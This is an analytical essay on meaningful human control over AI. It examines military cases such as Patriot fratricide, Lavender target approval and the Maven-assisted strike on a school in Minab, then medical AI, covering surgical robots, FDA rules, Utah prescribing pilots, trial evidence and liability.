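The American Patriot air defence system detects incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire with an operator's approval or automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

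According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the system mistook the Tornado for a radar-homing missile. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types found worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired. In the second case, the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the crew brought the launchers to a ready state without meaning to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched.

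Much of the danger arises because friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, so nearly a third of all its alarms would have been friendly aircraft. The board also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. A crew trained to expect missiles, with a minute to look, would find it hard to notice that a target was a friendly aircraft.

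These incidents fare differently under each standard. On paper, Patriot meets the ICRC's limits well, since its intended targets are missiles and aircraft, it defends a fixed area and people supervise it. It fails Horowitz and Scharre's third component because neither the testing nor the training gave crews effective control. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, now calls for realistic testing and understandable interfaces, both directly relevant to what went wrong. However, a system like Patriot can be exempt from the directive's senior review. The Geneva standard may not apply, because it requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with IHL. IHL mainly protects civilians and enemies who can no longer fight, and accidentally shooting down an ally does not necessarily violate it.

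The crew couldn't take longer to decide, because a real missile would have hit the battery in that time. Narrower criteria for recognising missiles, working identification equipment, better communication with other units and practice in spotting false alarms could have helped, but only if they were in place before the radar detected anything.

### Lavender: twenty seconds to approve

Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, raises a different problem because its operators had more time to review targets than they used. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender rated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the interviews, officers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising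 a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They did so knowing from a sample check that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. This account and the officers' testimony can be partly compatible, since officers may have skipped an examination that the rules required. The testimony is anonymous, and no outside body has published an audit of the approvals.

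If their account is accurate, the check could hardly have reduced errors. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, and confirming a target's sex would catch only the women among them. Checking the whole list at twenty seconds a name would take about 206 hours, compared with 9,250 hours at fifteen minutes a name. The longer check is roughly a year's work for five people, which is little labor for an army at war. Speed was therefore a choice, and most of those officers, unlike the Patriot crews, could have looked longer.

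Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the US or Geneva definitions, because people approved the targets and other people dropped the bombs. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it, although the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds also does not meet Horowitz and Scharre's requirement that the decision be informed. A useful standard for recommendation systems would have to regulate the review, including how long it takes, what evidence the reviewer consults and how often the reviewer rejects a target.

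The officers said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior militant commander. People chose those limits, and even a perfectly accurate list of militants would have left them in place.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, a US military system built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help find targets. In the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November 2026 in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

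A total of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. The review could still have been careful at that rate, since many people can work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before the war. Spending twenty minutes on each target would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. Judging the review would require knowing how many people took part, how long they spent on each target and when someone had last confirmed what was there.

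One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The evidence about it falls into three groups, which public debate often mixes together:

- **Established:** the strike killed about 120 children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.
- **Reported:** press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
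- **Disputed:** whether Maven contributed to the mistake. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

Palantir's statement could be true even if the software displayed the wrong target. If an old record listed the building as military and Maven displayed it accurately, the fault was in the data. But "no evidence" is weak reassurance while the investigation is unpublished, because the public cannot see the records that could show a software fault.

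The reported causes call for different remedies. If the intelligence was outdated, another reviewer would have helped only if they had newer information, such as a recent image of the building. If officers ignored warnings, people already had the information and the authority to stop, so a stricter approval step might have changed nothing. If officers relied too much on AI, the problem was automation bias, and the remedy is more time and an independent source. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say which remedy would have saved the children until it publishes its findings.

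The system reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A final human decision places someone legally in charge, but that person may have had no way to discover that the target was a school. A developer that cannot see how a customer used its model can do little to correct it.

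### Could autonomy reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could make war less deadly for civilians. Russia told the September meeting that such weapons can significantly reduce harm, and the US argued in 2020 that autonomous functions can carry out a commander's intent more accurately and reliably. A weapon that recognises its target in the last seconds can correct for movement, or abort if the target is not there. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that a robot does not need to protect itself. It could therefore wait for certainty before firing at a car that fails to stop at a checkpoint, where a frightened soldier might shoot sooner.

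These are real advantages, and they resemble the case for using formulas instead of judges to decide bail. But bail researchers could observe what released defendants did. Nobody has published a comparable test of autonomous and human targeting in combat, where the side that strikes often cannot or does not establish whom it killed. The argument so far therefore shows only that autonomy could reduce harm per attack.

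Critics reply, first, that identifying people is much harder than identifying equipment. A tank is recognisable wherever it is, but a soldier who is surrendering may differ from one who is fighting only in a gesture, and a civilian may carry a rifle to guard livestock. The ICRC's proposed ban rests largely on this difference between people and equipment. A machine's ability to wait before firing does little to protect surrendering soldiers if it cannot recognise surrender.

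Cheaper and faster targeting may also lead to more attacks. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes and 10% hit the wrong target. If automation halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, wrong strikes rise from 100 to 150. More strikes might also end a war sooner, so the total could still fall, but a lower error rate alone doesn't show that it would. The speed of the first day in Iran makes this a practical concern.

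The case for autonomy is much stronger for shooting down incoming missiles than for hunting people. An incoming missile is always a military target, the weapon covers a limited area, and waiting for a person to approve each shot may lead to the deaths of those it protects. Patriot's record shows that even the limits on missile defences need testing against friendly aircraft as well as enemy missiles. When the target is a person and there is time to check, the possible gain in precision does not justify giving up a human decision, provided the person deciding has enough time and evidence to refuse.

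## Meaningful human control in medicine

Doctors make decisions in order to help the patient, who usually hears about them beforehand and can agree, refuse or ask another doctor. Someone whom a weapon might strike can do none of these things. In medicine, control therefore belongs partly to the patient, and two patients with the same tumour may reasonably choose different treatments. (An insurer that denies care is in a different position, since its own money is at stake.)

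Refusing treatment protects patients against only one kind of error. A patient whom software wrongly diagnoses with cancer can ask for another test before agreeing to surgery, but one whom it wrongly clears has no treatment to refuse and little reason to seek a second opinion. Waiting for a person to check the software's result can also do harm, because a stroke or haemorrhage causes more damage the longer it goes untreated.

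### Definitions in health care

Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 publications from 2016 to 2021 and found no robust definition of meaningful human control for health. In 28 of them, the concept took up only one or two paragraphs. Only eight publications mentioned tracking and tracing, the two conditions proposed by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Passages that identified the people in control named clinicians 25 times and patients only five times.

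Hille and colleagues propose dividing control into three activities. Designers, legislators and researchers *enable* it, for example by building systems that clinicians can question. Clinicians, and sometimes patients, *enact* it. Someone then has to *evaluate* whether the control worked, but Hille and colleagues found very little in their review on who should do this. The scheme is useful for assigning jobs, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether thirty seconds per scan is enough.

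The review also warns of a "labelling gap", in which people treat the label "meaningful human control" as proof that using a system is justified. For example, a surgeon may have full control of a robot that should not be used for the operation. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) builds on the same three activities and makes a similar point about regulation. It argues that the EU's AI Act is necessary but insufficient, because the Act mainly covers whether a system is safe to operate, and a safe system may still not be the best choice for a particular patient.

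### Surgical robots

In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) use "meaningful" to exclude arrangements in which a surgeon approves the robot's actions without enough time or information for an informed judgement. The other requirements for control depend on how much the robot does by itself.

| Level | What the robot does | Example | What control requires |
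|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements, scaling them down and removing tremor | The da Vinci system | The design provides it, since the surgeon directs every movement |
| 1 | Constrains or corrects the surgeon's movements | A robot that resists entering a forbidden region | Time, information and a way to override the correction |
| 2 | Performs a task that the surgeon selects | ROBODOC, which mills bone | Hands-free monitoring and prompt override |
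| 3 | Proposes a plan | CyberKnife, which delivers radiotherapy | Understanding the plan, comparing it with alternatives and deciding in time |

Two robots at the same level may need different supervision. ROBODOC works on rigid bone, which the software can measure precisely. STAR, a research robot that has stitched the bowel of an anaesthetised pig, is also at level 2, but soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow, so the surgeon has to watch the robot more closely.

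At level 4 a robot performs a whole procedure under supervision, and at level 5 it needs no supervision. Ficuciello and colleagues considered both remote in 2019. Robots have since come closer to level 4. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without human help.

Robots could let less experienced surgeons join tiny blood vessels, an operation that few surgeons can now do. But a surgeon who could not do the operation unaided may not notice when the robot is doing it badly. Requiring meaningful human control could therefore prevent the patients who would benefit most from the robot from being treated with it, unless hospitals can train people to supervise operations they have never mastered.

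Ficuciello and colleagues also suggest that surgeons may sometimes have to give up control. If an aneurysm is bleeding, a robot might stabilise the patient before a surgeon could approve its plan. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy" because the robot would act without approval, but only on a limited task. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, people could still be in control if they had chosen the task, tested the robot on it and accepted responsibility beforehand. An anaesthetised patient cannot object during the operation, so surgeons should explain beforehand what the robot will do and when a surgeon can stop it.

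### What a patient can contest

*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) lists 13 pieces of information that a patient needs to contest a diagnosis, grouped under four things the patient might challenge.

| Dimension | Why it matters to the patient | What the patient can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Privacy, and harm from wrong records | Which data the system used and where they came from |
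| Bias | Discrimination | What data trained the system, who labelled them, and which biases the testers looked for |
| Performance | Harm from a wrong diagnosis | How accurate the system is, how testers measured this, which findings mattered most, what else the illness could be, and what would reopen the diagnosis |
| Division of labour | Harm from a badly organised process | What the AI did, what the staff did, and who is responsible |

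Doctors would have to tell every patient when AI had given advice, but would only have to provide the rest of this information to anyone who contests the diagnosis. Ploug and Holm want comparable requirements for human diagnosticians, who can also be biased and cannot fully reconstruct their own reasoning. Their requirements for AI do not include tracing every calculation, so hospitals could still use the most accurate models.

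Few patients could use an accuracy figure to show that their own diagnosis was wrong. They are more likely to spot an error in the data, such as a scan that belongs to someone else. For most other errors, they need another expert. Holm (2024) adds a right to a second opinion and a right to refuse AI involvement. A second opinion helps much less if the other clinic uses the same software, which would probably repeat the mistake.

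### Can a clinician review the basis?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but Congress exempted some software that only supports decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the exemption. As CITI Program summarises them, the four conditions are that the software

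- does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
- displays or analyses medical information;
- supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating illness; and
- lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Under the fourth condition, the FDA also considers how automated the software is and how much time the user has, according to the National Law Review. A program that suggests a drug and cites the relevant guideline could qualify, but one that tells a nurse to act on suspected sepsis within minutes probably could not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still does not define when a decision is time-critical.

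The test depends on what a professional *could* review, so software does not become a regulated device just because a doctor accepts every suggestion unread. The FDA also does not need to review the accuracy of exempt software. Both rules make sense if doctors reliably catch bad advice, but the evidence on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they do.

Software that diagnoses without a clinician cannot use the exemption. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first such device, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It went through the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- and moderate-risk device. The FDA assesses the evidence and sets conditions for the new type, and later devices can usually get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk devices need full premarket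 approval.

In the trial behind that decision, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 819 patients in primary care. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. At those rates, if 250 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the system would detect about 218, miss about 32, and wrongly refer about 70. An eye specialist examines everyone the system refers, which corrects the false positives. Nobody examines the 32 missed patients, so they depend on the next routine test to detect their disease.

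### Prescribing in Utah

Utah has begun testing software that prescribes medication. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the state waived the legal requirements that would have prevented this and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The first pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about side effects and other medicines. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor.

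The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample, which is closer to an audit than to prior review.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still doing so in July, but that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

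About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. The reported disagreements between the system and doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

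Doctronic reports that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News (2026)). Agreement is a poor measure of safety for routine renewals. If doctors would approve 99 of every 100 requests, software that approved everything would also match them 99% of the time, while letting through every dangerous request. Finding no dangerous renewals in a small sample is also weak evidence of safety. If *n* checks find none, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So 250 such checks rule out only rates above about 1.2%, and ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks.

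In October 2026 Utah went further and approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. An initial prescription is harder than a renewal because no doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Doctors must still review every acne case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), so the software has little autonomy for now. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports two other new pilots, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans.

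### Advising, sorting and acting alone

Trials of medical AI have tested three arrangements. In the first, AI advises a clinician, who makes the decision. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials of doctors using GPT-4, one on diagnosis (2024) and one on treatment (2025). Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that warned clinicians of possible mistakes in Kenyan clinics.

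In the second arrangement, AI **sorts** cases for people to read, as in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Its final results appeared this year in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). In the third, AI **acts alone**, as Microsoft's MAI-DxO did in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI describes the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

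| Arrangement | Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists reading X-rays with and without AI | No average gain in accuracy from the AI |
| Advising | Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 50 doctors, written cases | 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without; 92% for GPT-4 alone |
| Advising | Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 92 doctors, treatment decisions | 6.5 points higher with GPT-4, about equal to GPT-4 alone |
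| Advising | Korom and colleagues | 39,849 visits to 15 clinics | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Sorting | Gommers and colleagues | 105,934 women, randomised | 338 cancers found at screening, against 262 without AI |
| Acting alone | Microsoft AI | Simulated cases, very hard and more typical | 83% against 36% for doctors on the very hard cases, 80% against 47% on the typical ones |

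AI advice often fails because doctors use it badly. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, even though it was more accurate than most of them. They also treated its predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. Giving them the patient's clinical history did help. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

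The later trials are more encouraging. GPT-4 helped doctors choose treatments, and the Kenyan system fitted the work well because it ran in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible problem. But physicians identified the errors in the Kenyan study from visit records, and the study did not show that patients recovered better.

MASAI is the most useful of these studies for a hospital because it took place in ordinary screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The share of healthy women wrongly called back stayed at about 1.5%.

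The trial mainly measured how many women were diagnosed with breast cancer between screenings, after a mammogram that had seemed clear. There were 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, though the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result meets the trial's criterion of ruling out a 20% increase, but it does not establish a reduction.

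Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have surfaced later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would have been unnecessary. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, reportedly rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Any harmless cancers found also contributed to that rise, so its benefit is uncertain too. Later screening rounds should help to show how many of the cancers were harmless.

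At least one radiologist read every image in MASAI, so the trial provides no evidence for letting software clear women alone. MAI-DxO is better evidence of what AI can do unaided. It outperformed the doctors by a very large margin when both had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. But a simulated patient supplies information on request, whereas a real one may forget a symptom or fail to return for a test. The doctors were also generalists, and a real patient with a very hard case would normally see specialists. The result makes a strong case for trials with real patients, in which researchers can measure health as well as correct diagnoses.

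### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who supervises AI has to be able to recognise its mistakes, and may lose that ability by relying on the AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

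The fall of six percentage points is hard to explain by chance, but this was not a randomised trial, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier rate without it, which supports this possibility. Either the software was helping very little or something besides skill had changed. The study justifies measuring skill loss properly, but it does not prove how large the loss is.

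Losing a skill matters a great deal if the doctor is supposed to be the safeguard, and less if the software always works and the hospital never needs the doctor to do without it. Hospitals could have doctors perform some procedures unaided to maintain their skills, but those patients would lose any benefit of the software. Practising on recorded cases avoids this, although it does not train the hand movements a colonoscopy needs. The radiologists in the MASAI trial were moderately to highly experienced, so its results may not hold for radiologists who have always read mammograms with AI.

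### A radiologist who overrules a better system

Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans for a single disease and gets 100 wrong, while a radiologist reading the same scans gets 200 wrong. Both are wrong on 60, so they disagree on 180 scans, and the system is right on 140 of those. If the radiologist overrules the system every time they disagree, she corrects 40 of its errors and adds 140 new ones.

She has meaningful control by Ficuciello and colleagues' standard, as long as she has the time and information to judge each scan. The patients would still do better without her. This is an example of the labelling gap, because her control makes her answerable for the diagnoses but does not justify the hospital's arrangement.

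Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma distinguish three responses to such disagreements: deferring to the AI, overruling it, or asking a second human. Suppose a second radiologist, also right 80% of the time, settles all 180 disputes. If her mistakes are independent of the others', 36 of the 180 diagnoses will be wrong, compared with 40 if the hospital defers to the system, so the 180 extra readings avoid four errors. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because radiologists tend to misread the same scans.

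The radiologist should overrule the system when she has information the system lacks, such as that a shadow is a scar from an old operation. If she disagrees without a reason of that kind, she is probably wrong.

A doctor who overrules software's correct diagnosis is not automatically liable if the patient is harmed. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that she fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused the injury. A note of her reason would help her considerably. As accurate software becomes part of ordinary practice, overruling it without a reason will be harder to defend. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that the law then gave doctors an incentive to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes most of its value.

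The hospital may be liable as her employer, or for its own failings if it gave her thirty seconds to read each scan. The manufacturer has a good defence because its system was right. Ficuciello and colleagues apply similar reasoning to surgeons, who may be responsible for harm that proper supervision would have prevented, but can defend themselves by showing that they supervised the robot carefully.

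### A patient who wants a human opinion

Suppose software misses 10% of cancers and a doctor misses 20%, and a patient with a 5% chance of having cancer wants only the doctor to assess her. Her choice raises the risk of a missed cancer from five in 1,000 to ten in 1,000. Competent adults can refuse treatment altogether, so she should be free to accept this smaller risk, provided someone has told her the figures. The case is weaker for a parent choosing for a child, because the child bears the risk.

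The human reasons that a medical system must track include the patient's own. If a patient has chosen to have only a doctor read her scan, a hospital that secretly used the software on it would make fewer mistakes but would ignore her decision. Her preference still should not set the rule for everyone, because if 100,000 patients like her saw only the doctor by default, 500 more of them would have a missed cancer.

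Refusing the software is also a different claim from demanding a doctor, whose time another patient may need. Holm's list includes a right to "human only" care, but a health service short of radiologists might reasonably make a patient wait longer for it. She may not want the doctor's less accurate reading. If she mainly wants someone to listen and explain, the hospital could have the software read the scan and a doctor discuss the result with her.

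If the doctor misses her cancer, her informed choice should largely protect the doctor against a claim for not using the software, but it does not excuse a careless reading. If nobody told her that the doctor was twice as likely to miss a cancer, she could argue that she never gave informed consent, though the rules on what doctors must disclose vary between states and countries.

If the patient had relied on the software alone and it had missed her cancer, no doctor would have made the mistake. Under American Medical Association policy, developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis because they are best placed to manage the risk, but that policy does not bind courts. A new EU directive treats software as a product. For products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, it lets an injured patient claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence,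 but the patient must still show that the software was defective. The maker of this software disclosed that it misses one cancer in ten, so missing hers would not obviously make it defective.

Utah's arrangement leaves liability largely to existing law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla's acne pilot, preserves the right of physically harmed users to seek any remedy under laws the state has not waived. They would still have to establish whether the company, the reviewing doctor or both were at fault.
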